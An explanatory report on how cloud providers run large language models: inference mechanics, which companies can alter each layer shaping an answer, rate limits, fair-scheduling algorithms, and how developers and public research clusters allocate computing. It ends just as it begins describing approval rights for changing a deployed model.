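# Running large language models in the cloud: operation, monitoring, access and control of shared computing

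## How a model runs in a data centre and what sets its behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone with a copy of that file can run or alter the model. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. Some people run models on a computer at home, using weights that a developer has published. Most people send their questions over the internet to a data centre, where somebody else's computers produce the answers.

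A person may reach a model through several companies. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic may run its own service, and may also sell the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which owns or rents out the computers. If the developer has published the weights, an inference provider such as Together AI or Fireworks AI can run them and sell the answers without the developer's involvement. A user with enough skill can also rent chips and run such a model alone.

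The same weights can behave differently in each of these places, because the instructions, settings, filters and other systems around them also affect the output, and different companies control these. The user sees only the reply, but knowing how the request was handled helps identify who could have changed that reply.

### From the customer's key to the reply

Suppose an online shop runs a help assistant on a rented model, and a customer asks about a late parcel. The shop's software combines the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions for the assistant), the earlier turns of the conversation and the new question. It sends them to an endpoint, the network address at which one provider offers one model. The software also sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the shop's account.

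A gateway receives the request, checks the key and confirms that the shop has allowance left. Providers usually count this allowance in tokens (units of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes). Modular's *What is LLM inference infrastructure?*, a guide from a company that sells serving software, also places the input filter here. The filter is a separate program that screens the text for jailbreaks (wordings meant to get a model to break its rules), hostile instructions and leaked secrets. If it rejects the text, the large model never receives the question, and the customer sees a refusal that the model didn't write.

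A busy service runs many replicas, each a copy of the model on its own group of chips, and an internal router picks one for each request. (Some companies that forward requests to one of several inference providers are also called routers.) The router's rule can be very simple. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces the rule in the August 2025 code of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Each replica's score is four times the number of requests waiting there plus the number already running, and the router sends the request to the replica with the lowest score. A replica with 36 running requests and none waiting scores 36, so it is chosen over one with 30 running and two waiting, which scores 38.

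That rule doesn't account for which replica has already processed the conversation, so it can cause repeated work and delay. Saturn Cloud's *What an LLM Inference Stack Actually Looks Like*, a vendor's guide, describes four replicas that take requests in strict rotation. One replica processes a conversation's second turn and stores the intermediate results. The third turn goes to another replica, which has nothing stored and must process the whole history again. Choosing the replica with the stored results can save anything from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, and the choice takes a few milliseconds at most.

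The request joins a queue on the chosen replica. The serving engine, the program that runs the model on the chips, processes the prompt and then generates the answer one token at a time. It stops when the model produces a special end token, the answer reaches its length limit, or a stop word specified by the shop appears. An output filter checks the text. Since most services show the answer as it is generated, the filter has to check unfinished text or hold some of it back. The reply returns through the gateway with a token count for billing and a short code for why the answer ended.

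### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

The engine processes a request in two phases, prefill and decode, which place different demands on the hardware. In prefill, the engine processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the chips can multiply large matrices in parallel, which is what they do best. At the end of the pass, the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the engine uses these probabilities to draw the first token of the answer. Decode produces the remaining tokens one per pass, because each token depends on the one before it.

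A model has many layers, and in each layer it compares the current token with every earlier one. For each earlier token it needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model weights each earlier token by how well its key matches the current token, then averages the values using those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the engine stores them in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token.

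Decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. To produce a single token, the chip has to fetch all the weights from its memory, and if it is serving only one conversation, it does very little arithmetic with each one. The engine therefore batches conversations, advancing many of them by one token in the same pass, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them. The number of conversations in a batch is limited mainly by how much cache fits in memory beside the weights.

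Early serving programs wasted much of that memory. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, found that only 20.4 to 38.2 per cent of the cache memory in the systems they profiled held real token data. Those systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory per request, long enough for the longest permitted answer, but most answers were much shorter. PagedAttention adapts a method from operating systems. It divides the cache into small blocks, assigns them only when a conversation needs them, and records where each conversation's blocks are. The team built vLLM on this method. In their own tests, it handled two to four times the traffic of the leading systems of the day, FasterTransformer and Orca, at the same latency (the delay that users experience).

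The method is now common. In the code that Gordic describes, a block holds 16 tokens by default, so a prompt of 17 tokens takes two blocks and no conversation wastes more than 15 slots. After every step, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones may join, which engineers call continuous batching. The scheduler serves answers already under way before it admits new prompts, and it can split a very long prompt, such as a 200-page contract, so that it does not hold up other requests. Operators can also run prefill and decode on separate machines and pass the cache between them, since prefill needs a lot of arithmetic and decode needs fast memory.

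### What one conversation costs in memory

The size of the cache follows from the shape of the model:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel, and the head size is the length of its list of numbers. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. With 2-byte numbers, the product is 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kB, per token. (Modular gives roughly 320 KB for the same model, which is the same amount at 1,024 bytes to the kilobyte.) An 8,000-token conversation takes 2.6 GB.

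The weights of this model take up about 140 GB. A machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 8 × 80 = 640 GB of fast memory. Loading the weights leaves 500 GB, which is enough for about 190 such conversations at once.

The figure of 190 conversations is an upper limit, because the engine needs some working memory and the operator sets how much of each chip's memory it may fill. At 80 per cent, Gordic's illustrative value, 372 GB remain and the number drops to about 140. Long conversations reduce it much further. At 128,000 tokens, one conversation takes about 40 GB, and a dozen fill the machine. If all the conversations belong to the shop's assistant and begin with the same 1,600-token system prompt, the engine can store that prompt once for all of them (prefix caching), and about 238 fit instead of 190.

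The memory a model needs per token depends as much on its design as on its size. The older 13-billion-weight model that Kwon and colleagues used as their example needs 800 KB per token, two and a half times as much as the 70-billion-weight model. This is because the older model keeps a separate set of keys and values for every head, while in the newer one many heads share eight sets.

The eight chips cost the same per hour however many people use them, so providers put unrelated users on the same machine to lower the cost of each token. The time a decode step takes is roughly proportional to the amount of data read from memory. With one conversation on the machine, each step reads 140 GB of weights and 2.6 GB of cache, about 143 GB in all, and yields one token. With 190 conversations, each step reads the weights once and all the caches, 638 GB in all, and yields 190 tokens. This is 3.4 GB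 per token, a little under a fortieth of what the single conversation needs.

Each token costs roughly one fortieth as much on a full machine as on a machine with a single user. However, each step takes about four and a half times as long on the full machine, so every user's answer appears more slowly. A customer can have a machine to itself, but it pays for the unused capacity. Nearly everyone else is a tenant, a customer who shares the same chips with others.

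### What shapes an answer

The weights are the first of ten things that shape the reply to the parcel question. They hold what the model learned, so changing them makes a different model, even if the name stays the same.

Adapters are small sets of extra weights, produced by fine-tuning, that adjust a model's main weights for a particular customer or task. An adapter takes up megabytes, while the model takes up gigabytes, so an operator can load the model once and serve many customers' versions from it. Saturn Cloud treats this as the economic basis for serving many fine-tuned models. Two tenants on the same chips may therefore be using what are in effect different models, and the engine has to attach the right adapter to each request.

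System prompts are the easiest layer to change, since a new one takes effect with the next request and needs no training. The shop writes its own. In its own chat application, the developer writes the system prompt, which most users never see. Before prefill, the serving software wraps the conversation in a template, a pattern of markers that separates the speakers. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the customer sends none.

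Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers. More reasoning tends to help on hard problems, but it costs more money because 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 10,000 decode steps and, in the model above, 3.3 GB of cache. An operator short of chips therefore has a motive to lower the default. Sometimes the choice is between separate products. For example, Google Cloud lists reasoning and non-reasoning versions of xAI's Grok 4.20.

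Sampling settings control how the engine draws a token from the model's probabilities. The best known is temperature. If the model gives "tomorrow" a probability of 0.8 and "Friday" 0.2, then at temperature 1 the engine draws in those proportions. At 0.5 it squares both numbers and rescales them, which raises "tomorrow" to 0.94. At 2 it takes square roots before rescaling, which lowers "tomorrow" to 0.67. Another setting, top-p, drops the least likely tokens before the draw. The customer can also restrict the output with a grammar. In Gordic's example, the engine rules out every token that would not lead to "Positive" or "Negative", so the model can produce only those two words, even when it gives other tokens higher probabilities.

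Filters can block requests, and they can also determine which model answers. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data retention* explains that when a safety classifier on Bedrock declines a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the customer can have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it.

Routing can have the same effect without any refusal. Foundry, Microsoft's counterpart to Bedrock, includes an optional model router that sends each query to whichever Claude model it rates as most suitable, so a customer who switches it on no longer chooses the weights used for each query. Microsoft, which sells the service, advertises savings of up to 50 per cent and improved user satisfaction from the router.

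The surrounding software consists of the serving engine, the template and the tools that a model can call, such as web search or a program for running code. Some of it, such as speculative decoding, should not change the answers. In speculative decoding, a faster method proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the faster method gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the large model gives it 0.3, the engine keeps the token with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the faster method did. The results provably follow the large model's own probabilities, provided that the code is correct. Tools do change the answers, since a model that can look up the parcel gives a better answer than the same weights without the lookup.

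The number format sets how precisely the machine stores the weights. vLLM supports 8-bit and 4-bit formats as well as the usual 16-bit. At 8 bits, the 140 GB of weights shrink to 70 GB, and the eight-chip machine has room for about 217 of the 8,000-token conversations. But the smaller formats round every weight, which can make the model's answers worse. The loss in quality is often small at 8 bits and tends to be larger at 4. It also varies by task, so a customer who tests only easy questions may miss it.

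Hardware can also affect a model's answers. Computers round as they add, so the last digits of a sum depend on the order of the additions, which can change with the type of chip and even the batch size. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. The same prompt can therefore produce two different answers even with all deliberate randomness switched off. Faults in chips or routing harm answers much more than these rounding differences do.

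### Who can alter each layer

When a customer buys a model through a cloud provider, either the provider or the model's developer may run it. Each of the three large providers sells models of both kinds, though their arrangements differ.

Amazon Bedrock gives the cloud provider the most complete control. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each developer in each region, copies the developer's model and serving software into it, and runs the model there. The developer has no access to the account, its logs or customers' prompts, so it cannot replace the weights or adjust a setting on a live machine itself. It has to deliver a new version for AWS to install. The one exception on data is that AWS passes prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to Anthropic, and customers must agree to this before using either model.

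Google's equivalent, long known as Vertex AI, is now called the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Its main Claude offering is labelled "Google managed". Google operates it, sets the quotas and decides when each model retires, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Those retirement dates can differ from Anthropic's own, so a model may be withdrawn from one platform while it is still available on the other. Customers can either let requests go to any region with free capacity or keep them within the United States or the European Union.

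Who runs a model in Microsoft Foundry depends on the model. Microsoft runs the OpenAI models that it sells on Azure, its cloud. It also hosts many other developers' models on a pay-per-token basis. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older version of the Foundry portal, says that Microsoft does not share prompts with those developers. Anthropic operates the inference for Claude, even on Azure's machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* and Microsoft's own announcement. Customers can choose to run Claude on Anthropic's infrastructure instead. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* places this setting in the model version menu, where it is easy to overlook. The version on Azure lacks code execution and several other tools.

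Amazon and Google also offer services in which the developer runs the model. In Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the service while AWS provides the login, access control and billing. Google Cloud sells an "Anthropic managed" Claude alongside its own Claude offering. When Amazon bills a customer for Claude, either Amazon or Anthropic may be running the model.

The table below names the parties that are technically able to change each layer, whether or not their contracts allow it. The cloud column covers models that the cloud provider runs, as on Bedrock, in Google's managed offering and for OpenAI's models on Azure. The first column is the better guide for Claude in Foundry and the other developer-run products.

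| Layer | Developer's own service | Developer's model sold and run by a cloud provider | Open weights run by an inference provider | Open weights run by the user on rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Developer supplies new versions; cloud provider installs them and holds the copy | Inference provider, starting from the published file | User |
| Fine-tuned add-ons | Developer; customer where the service offers fine-tuning | Cloud provider; customer where the service offers fine-tuning | Inference provider; customer where the service offers fine-tuning | User |
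| System prompt | Developer in its own applications; customer through the API | Customer; cloud provider could add text | Customer; inference provider could add text | User |
| Reasoning effort | Customer, within the developer's levels and defaults | Customer, within the levels on offer | Customer; inference provider sets defaults | User |
| Sampling settings | Customer, within the developer's limits | Customer, within the limits on offer | Customer; inference provider sets defaults | User |
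| Filters | Developer; customer can add its own | Cloud provider, in some cases with the developer; customer can add its own | Inference provider; customer can add its own | User |
| Routing | Developer | Cloud provider; customer may choose the region | Inference provider, and any intermediary that forwards requests | User |
| Surrounding software | Developer; customer for its own tools | Cloud provider, partly with software from the developer; customer for its own tools | Inference provider; customer for its own tools | User |
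| Number format | Developer | Cloud provider, probably by agreement with the developer | Inference provider | User |
| Hardware | Developer, and any company that rents it chips | Cloud provider | Inference provider, and any company that rents it chips | Chip owner; user chooses from what is on offer |

The entry for number format in the cloud column is partly a guess. AWS copies the developer's own serving software, so the format presumably comes with it, but the contracts between developers and cloud providers are private. The entry for weights is also uncertain, because a cloud provider that holds a copy could alter it. Doing so would risk a valuable business relationship, and nothing in the documentation suggests that any provider does it. Contracts and reputation restrain them, but a customer has little way of checking either from outside.

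Customers are most exposed to unannounced changes when an inference provider runs an open-weight model. The model's developer has no role in the service and may not know that it exists. The provider chooses the number format, the template and the defaults, and because it competes largely on price, it has an ongoing incentive to choose the cheaper option. Careful providers publish these choices, but if a provider doesn't, the customer sees only the model's name and has to trust the provider about the rest.

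A deployment's name is weak evidence of which model is running. In Foundry, a customer can call a deployment almost anything, and Anthropic notes that the application then sends that name in the "model" field. This can mislead an engineer who reads the field even if nobody meant to deceive, because the label may be one that a colleague at the same company typed months ago.

A user who runs open weights on rented chips controls every layer except the machine, but also has to do the work a provider would otherwise do, including loading the model and tuning the engine. There are no filters unless the user builds them. The owner of the chips still controls the building, the hardware and usually the lowest layers of software. Attestation, a signed hardware report of which software a machine has loaded, can reduce how much the user has to take on trust in the parts the owner controls.

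## Dividing shared computing capacity

When customers share chips, a burst of long requests from one customer slows everyone else's answers. If demand exceeds what the chips can process, the provider has to choose whose requests to delay and whose to refuse. It makes part of that choice publicly, through rate limits, reservations, priority levels and discounts for work that can wait. Customers can't see the rest, which happens in the scheduler, the part of the serving engine that picks the next request from the queue. Developers face the same problem on a larger scale because they have to divide chips between serving customers and their own research and training.

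### Limits on requests and tokens

A rate limit caps how much a customer may send in a given time. Providers commonly limit both requests per minute and tokens per minute, and a customer who reaches either limit must wait before sending more. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives the example of an account allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Twenty requests of 100 tokens each would reach the request limit while using little more than 1 per cent of the token allowance.

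Providers differ in what they count towards a customer's limit. For each request, OpenAI counts either the customer's maximum answer length or an estimate of the request's size, whichever is larger. If the shop's parcel assistant sends 1,000-token prompts and allows answers of up to 4,000 tokens, every request uses 4,000 tokens of allowance, even when the answer is two lines long. Lowering the maximum to 300 cuts that to 1,000. According to its *Rate limits*, Anthropic counts answer tokens as the model generates them, ignores the maximum, and leaves out input read from its cache. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can therefore send 10 million if 80 per cent of them come from the cache. This helps customers who repeat long instructions, but not those who send a new document each time.

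Rate limits are simple to run and keep a runaway script from filling the queue. They restrict new and small customers most, because providers raise them as customers spend more. A customer enters OpenAI's lowest paid tier after paying $5 and its highest after paying $1,000. Willison (2025) reports in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* that, until September 2025, the GPT-5 limit was 30,000 tokens a minute in the lowest paid tier and 40 million in the highest, over 1,300 times as much. OpenAI then raised the lowest limit to 500,000, which reduced the ratio to 80. Anthropic's standard tiers differ less, ranging from 2 million to 10 million input tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5, though new organisations may start below them.

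Anthropic describes its usage limits as maximums, "not guaranteed minimums", so customers may not always get capacity up to their limit. OpenAI also restricts how fast traffic may grow, even within the limits. Above 1 million input tokens a minute, its rule of thumb is an increase of at most 50 per cent every 15 minutes, so going from 1 million to 10 million takes roughly an hour and a half. That is too slow for a business whose customers all arrive at once, such as a ticket seller when sales open.

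### Paying for certainty, speed or patience

A customer that cannot risk having requests refused can reserve capacity. A reservation on Amazon Bedrock lasts one or three months and starts at 100,000 input and 10,000 output tokens a minute, according to AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost*. Requests beyond the reserved amount go to the standard service. OpenAI lets enterprise customers reserve capacity in dollars per minute, according to its *Reserved Tier for API Customers*. If a customer reserves $2 a minute and uses $2.75 worth of the model in one minute, it pays an extra 75 cents for that minute.

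That $2 reservation covers at most $86,400 of use in a 30-day month. But the allowance applies minute by minute, so a shop that is busy for eight hours a day can use no more than a third of that amount. Reservations therefore suit large customers with steady traffic. They leave less capacity for other customers, because the provider has to keep the reserved capacity available or be able to take it back at once.

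Paid priority changes the order of the queue without setting chips aside. Bedrock charges more for priority requests and serves them before standard ones. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* describes the limits of the company's equivalent, which was called priority processing until July 2026. If the fast service is already performing poorly and a customer's traffic is growing too quickly, OpenAI may process some of that customer's requests at standard speed and price. It makes no contractual promise about speed for GPT-6 Astra.

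When the chips are full, serving one request sooner delays another, so giving some customers priority makes those on the ordinary tier wait longer. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes the company's ordinary tier as "best-effort". Requests on its Priority Tier go ahead of all others, but Anthropic no longer sells that tier and doesn't support it on its newest models. Customers with older commitments still get priority on the models those commitments cover.

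Discounts for delayed work help to fill quiet hours. For flex processing, OpenAI charges the same lower rates as for large batches, but it responds more slowly and sometimes rejects requests, without charging for them, when it lacks capacity. These limits matter little to a researcher who wants 50,000 essays graded by the end of the week. The parcel assistant can't use flex processing because a customer is waiting for the reply.

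### Refusal under overload

When requests arrive faster than the engine can process them, it is better for the provider to refuse some quickly than to accept them all and answer too late to be useful. Each refusal includes a code that the customer's software can use to decide what to do. At OpenAI, code 429 can mean that the customer exceeded a limit or increased its traffic too quickly, while 503 with an overload message means that the model has too much traffic. In both cases the software should wait longer after each failed attempt and add a small random delay so that thousands of clients don't retry in the same second. Failed requests count towards OpenAI's per-minute limit, so resending continuously prolongs the problem.

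Google Cloud uses the 429 error to signal temporary competition for a shared resource. Its *Dynamic shared quota* explains that pay-as-you-go customers of a model draw on one large pool with no preset limits, and that each gets less when more of them are active. This avoids leaving allowances unused, but a small customer can't know in advance how much capacity it will get.

One such customer described the effect in a forum post, *~4–5% 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED Errors on Vertex AI*. About 4.6 per cent of 1,987 requests failed even after as many as six attempts, although the customer's usage was far below its reported quota. The failures clustered on particular days. This is one customer's own count and doesn't establish how common the problem is, but it is consistent with a shared pool that sometimes runs out of capacity for everyone using it.

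### Why equal numbers of requests are not equal shares

*Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most production services process requests in order of arrival. The customer who sends the most work therefore gets the most service. Per-minute request limits restrain that customer, but they also block the customer's requests when the chips are idle.

Taking turns between customers isn't fair either if their requests differ in length. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, compare a client whose requests have 2,000 tokens with one whose requests have 200. If the engine serves equal numbers of both, the first client gets ten times as many tokens. Output tokens also cost more than input tokens, since decode uses the chips less efficiently than prefill. The team therefore measures service in cost units:

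cost = input weight × input tokens + output weight × output tokens

With weights of 1 and 4, a request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 250-token answer costs 2,000 units.

The standard of fairness is max-min fairness, an older idea from network engineering. Every client is entitled to an equal share, and whatever a client doesn't need goes to those who want more. Suppose the machine can process 12,000 units of work a minute, client A asks for 20,000 and client B asks for 4,000. An equal share is 6,000, but B needs only 4,000, so A gets the remaining 8,000.

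| Rule | A receives | B receives | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to demand | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Fixed limit of 6,000 each | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Max-min fair sharing | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

Serving in proportion to demand gives each client half of what it asked for, so A's large demand leaves B with only 2,000 of the 4,000 it needs. It also rewards clients for overstating their demand. If A doubles its demand from 20,000 to 40,000, its allocation rises from 10,000 to about 10,900, and B's falls to about 1,100. Under fair sharing, each client is entitled to 6,000. B needs only 4,000, so the remaining 2,000 go to A, which then gets 8,000 and gains nothing by asking for more.

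A could still gain by pretending to be several clients. If it splits its demand over three accounts, the capacity is divided among four clients at 3,000 each, so A gets 9,000 and B only 3,000. Fair scheduling therefore depends on the provider knowing which accounts belong together, and identity checks on customers help establish this.

### The Virtual Token Counter

The Virtual Token Counter, or VTC, is the algorithm with which Sheng and colleagues approximate this division. It doesn't need to know the machine's capacity or the length of an answer in advance. The scheduler keeps a counter of cost units for each client, starting at zero, and follows these steps:

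1. A new request joins the queue. If its client has nothing else waiting, the scheduler raises that client's counter to the lowest counter among the clients already in the queue, unless it is higher already. If the queue is empty, the scheduler uses the counter of the client that left the queue last.
2. When the running batch has room, the scheduler finds the waiting client with the lowest counter and takes its oldest request.
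3. If that request fits in memory, the scheduler adds the cost of its prompt to the client's counter and moves the request into the batch. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the next request doesn't fit.
4. The engine processes the new prompts and generates one token for every request in the batch. After each such step, the scheduler adds the output weight to a client's counter for each of that client's running requests.
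5. Finished requests leave the batch, and the cycle continues from step 2.

The adjustment in step 1 stops clients from building up priority while idle. Suppose B sends nothing all morning and returns with its counter at 3,000, while A and a third client are at 50,000 and 52,000. Without the adjustment, the scheduler would put B's requests first until B had received 47,000 units of service. With it, B returns at 50,000, level with A. The team used a version without this step as one of the baselines in its tests.

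The guarantee concerns two clients who both have requests waiting throughout some period. The service they receive in that period differs by at most

2 × max(input weight × longest permitted prompt, output weight × most tokens that fit in the batch)

The bound is the same whether the period lasts a minute or a week. It holds because the scheduler always picks the waiting client with the lowest counter, which keeps the counters of waiting clients from differing by more than the maximum in that formula. While a client has requests waiting, step 1 doesn't change its counter, so the counter rises by exactly the amount of service the client receives. The difference in service between two such clients therefore can't exceed the gap between their counters at the start of the period plus the gap at the end.

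Sheng and colleagues also prove that a scheduler that keeps the chips busy and never interrupts a running request cannot guarantee a difference smaller than the output weight times the batch's capacity. Output tokens normally carry the larger weight, so VTC's guarantee is within a factor of two of the best possible.

The bound is tight over a day, but it can exceed what a machine generates in a minute. In one of the paper's test set-ups, the cache held 10,000 tokens. With an output weight of 4, the bound is 80,000 units, or 20,000 output tokens. The eight-chip machine with 500 GB of cache holds about 1.5 million tokens, which raises the bound to about 12 million units, or 3 million output tokens. Even at 8,000 tokens a second, the whole machine would need more than six minutes to generate that many.

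VTC can also give clients unequal shares. If a premium client has a weight of 2, the scheduler adds only half of the client's usage to its counter, so the client receives twice the service. Another variant predicts the length of each answer, for instance from the client's last five, adds the predicted usage to the counter at the start and corrects it later. This can narrow the typical gap in service between clients, but not the worst-case gap. The original VTC adds only about 100 lines of code to an existing serving system.

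### What token counts leave out

A scheduler can divide total service fairly and still leave a client waiting a long time. *Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a light client alongside a heavy one. Under FairInference, the system the paper proposes, the light client waited 3.2 seconds for its first token. Under VTC it waited 28 times as long, or about 90 seconds. Under SGLang, an open-source serving engine with no fairness rule, it waited 66 times as long as under FairInference, or about three and a half minutes.

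FairInference is designed to deliver each token within a fixed delay of when it would have arrived if the client had its fair share of the machine to itself, whatever other clients do. It predicts that arrival time, sets a deadline for each token, and gives priority to the clients closest to their deadlines. Where necessary, it also protects part of a light client's cache, because a heavy client can otherwise push stored results out of memory and force the engine to compute them again. The operator chooses the permitted delay. A delay of zero gives each client a fixed slice of the machine and leaves much of the machine idle, while a very long delay offers no protection. The figures come from the team's own two-client test, which used a performance model in place of the undisturbed machine, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size on a commercial service.

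Wei and colleagues object to counting tokens because many short requests and a few long ones can have the same total but differ in delay and in how fully they use the chips. Their system, Equinox, keeps two counters per client. The first adds each request's cost units divided by 1 + 0.1 × (waiting time + predicted running time). If the times are in seconds, a 2,000-unit request with a combined time of ten seconds adds only 1,000 to the counter. This moves clients with slow service up the queue. The second counter measures how much throughput and chip use the client's requests account for. Equinox serves the client with the lowest weighted sum of the two counters.

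In the Equinox paper's tests, the system achieved up to 1.3 times the throughput of VTC and a 60 per cent shorter wait for the first token. But it has to predict the length of answers, and the operator has to decide how to weigh customers' delays against chip efficiency. Customers cannot see how the operator makes this commercial decision.

### Model units at Databricks

Databricks, a company that sells data and AI services, applies a similar measure of computing work to its whole fleet. Chen, Hu and colleagues call this measure the model unit in *Reliable LLM Inference at Scale*. They assume that a replica can process a fixed number of units a minute, say 100, and estimate each request's units from its input and output lengths. Automated tests set the coefficients for this estimate for each model on each type of chip. Longer requests use more units, and long answers use more than long prompts.

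Databricks uses these units to allocate capacity to customers, choose a replica for each request, and decide when to start or stop replicas. The number of waiting requests would be a poor guide to when to start or stop replicas, because 50 long documents would count the same as 50 short questions. Databricks also sends each customer's requests to only a few servers, so the stored results are more likely to be there and a fault affects fewer customers.

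Databricks claims that adjusting the number of replicas to demand saved over 80 per cent in chip costs for models with bursty traffic, compared with constantly running enough replicas for peak demand. A saving of 80 per cent means that the average number of replicas was a fifth of the peak. That is plausible for office software that few people use at night, but a customer with steady traffic would save far less. The company's engineers call their cost estimates "structurally imperfect".

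Overload also caused the system that restarts broken servers to shut down healthy ones. It sends each server a small test request and restarts any that doesn't answer in time, but busy servers sometimes answered too late. After Databricks gave the test requests the highest priority in the queue, false alarms fell from several a week to none.

### How developers divide their own computing

Developers have to divide their chips among customers, research experiments, training new models and safety work. Outsiders know little about how they do it. OpenAI is the best-documented case, mostly through remarks by its executives and reports about its finances.

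When demand surged after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published an order of priority for computing capacity. Paying ChatGPT users came first, followed by existing commitments to API customers, then free users, and finally new API demand. The list covered only customers. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in an interview that autumn that Altman and Fidji Simo, the head of its applications business, decided how to divide capacity between research and products. Research leaders then divided their share among projects, he said.

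Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. Most of the research and development money paid for experiments and unreleased models, and only a minority paid for the final training of models that the public could use. Epoch worked from press reports based on leaks, so the estimate is only as reliable as those leaks, and it does not cover 2026.

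It is hard to trace how much computing a company gives to safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems, 20 per cent of the computing it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received this share. Nobody outside the company could have checked whether it was keeping the promise, because OpenAI published neither the total it had secured nor the amount the team used. The boundary between safety research and product development is also unclear, since an experiment that makes a model follow instructions better can count as either.

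When a developer commits computing capacity to customers by contract, it has less to move to research later. eWeek's *OpenAI Turns AI’s Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering* reported on Guaranteed Capacity, a 2026 scheme that let customers ask for a billion tokens a minute or more. OpenAI planned to sell it first come, first served until it ran out, and Altman said he expected capacity to remain short for some time. A university department that applies late or can't commit to a large purchase has to rely on whatever remains.

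Anthropic's entry-tier rate limits are 500,000 input tokens a minute for its Claude Fable 5 models and 2 million for Claude Opus 5.5. The lower limit may mean that Fable takes more computing to serve, but Anthropic also uses limits to prevent misuse, and an outsider can't separate the two reasons. In July 2025 it announced weekly limits for subscribers, explaining that a few people were running its coding tool around the clock. It didn't say what it would do with the capacity it recovered by restraining them.

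### Allocation on public research clusters

Operators of public clusters allocate chips by application, mostly free of charge, which helps researchers who would lose out in a market. These operators also publish more of their rules than companies do. The three largest schemes in the United States, the European Union and Britain differ most in whether they serve open research, small companies or national priorities.

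The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), is the most open to academics. According to a listing by Granted AI, a grant-search company, US-based researchers and teachers, non-profit bodies and public agencies may apply, and so may small companies that hold federal grants. Graduate students need a letter from a supervisor. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* adds that applicants must use an institutional email address, which ties each one to an organisation. The EuroHPC AI Factories, centres built around the European Union's shared supercomputers, reserve one set of calls for start-ups and smaller companies and run others for science. Britain's AI Research Resource, whose main machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, serves UK researchers and has also opened calls to companies.

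Reviewers judge NAIRR requests on merit and need. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on a request, but applicants must justify the amount, and a good project may receive only part of it or time on a different machine. According to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, the programme decides by the end of each month on requests received by the 15th of the previous month, so applicants may wait six to ten weeks.

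The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking allocates the European Union's share of each machine, and the host country allocates its own. Applications for small trial awards get a quick check, while outside experts review those for the largest awards. The British government keeps more discretion. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, runs open calls, but the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 proposed programme directors who could assign computing to projects of national importance at their discretion. This is faster than panel review, but it disadvantages good projects outside the government's priorities.

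The schemes also differ in which uses they bar. NAIRR projects must produce open and publishable results, which rules out confidential product development. The AI Factories invite such work from small companies, but the EuroHPC regulation directs the machines towards civilian uses. In Britain, the conditions depend on the call and on the university that runs the machine.

NAIRR also depends on donors. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) lists model services from OpenAI and Anthropic among the contributions, but marks those from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service as paused. A researcher who passes the public review and receives access to a company's model service is still subject to the company's limits and depends on its willingness to keep donating.

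Most checking happens before a project starts, in the review of its application, and after it ends, in reports and publications. While a project runs, the centres meter its hours and can suspend an account that breaks the rules. The meter records how many chips the project used and for how long, but not what it trained on them, so a team with an award for medical imaging could train something else for weeks before anyone compared its results with its proposal.

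## Deciding who may change or copy a deployed model

A company that controls part of a model service still has to decide which employees may change it. If every engineer can edit the system prompt of a popular chat application, one mistake or stolen password can change what millions of people read. Any engineer who can copy the weights can take a copy of the whole model outside the company. Companies limit these risks with permissions, which define what each employee may do, and with records of what employees did, which others can check later.

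### Four rights and a second person

Small teams often give everyone the same access to a running service. A safer scheme separates four rights. The right to read lets a person see a prompt, a setting or a file. The right to propose lets them submit a change, which has no effect yet. The right to approve lets them accept a colleague's proposal but not their own. The right to deploy lets them put the approved version on the machines that serve users. Most employees need only one or two of these rights.

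A change to a system prompt would then go through these steps:

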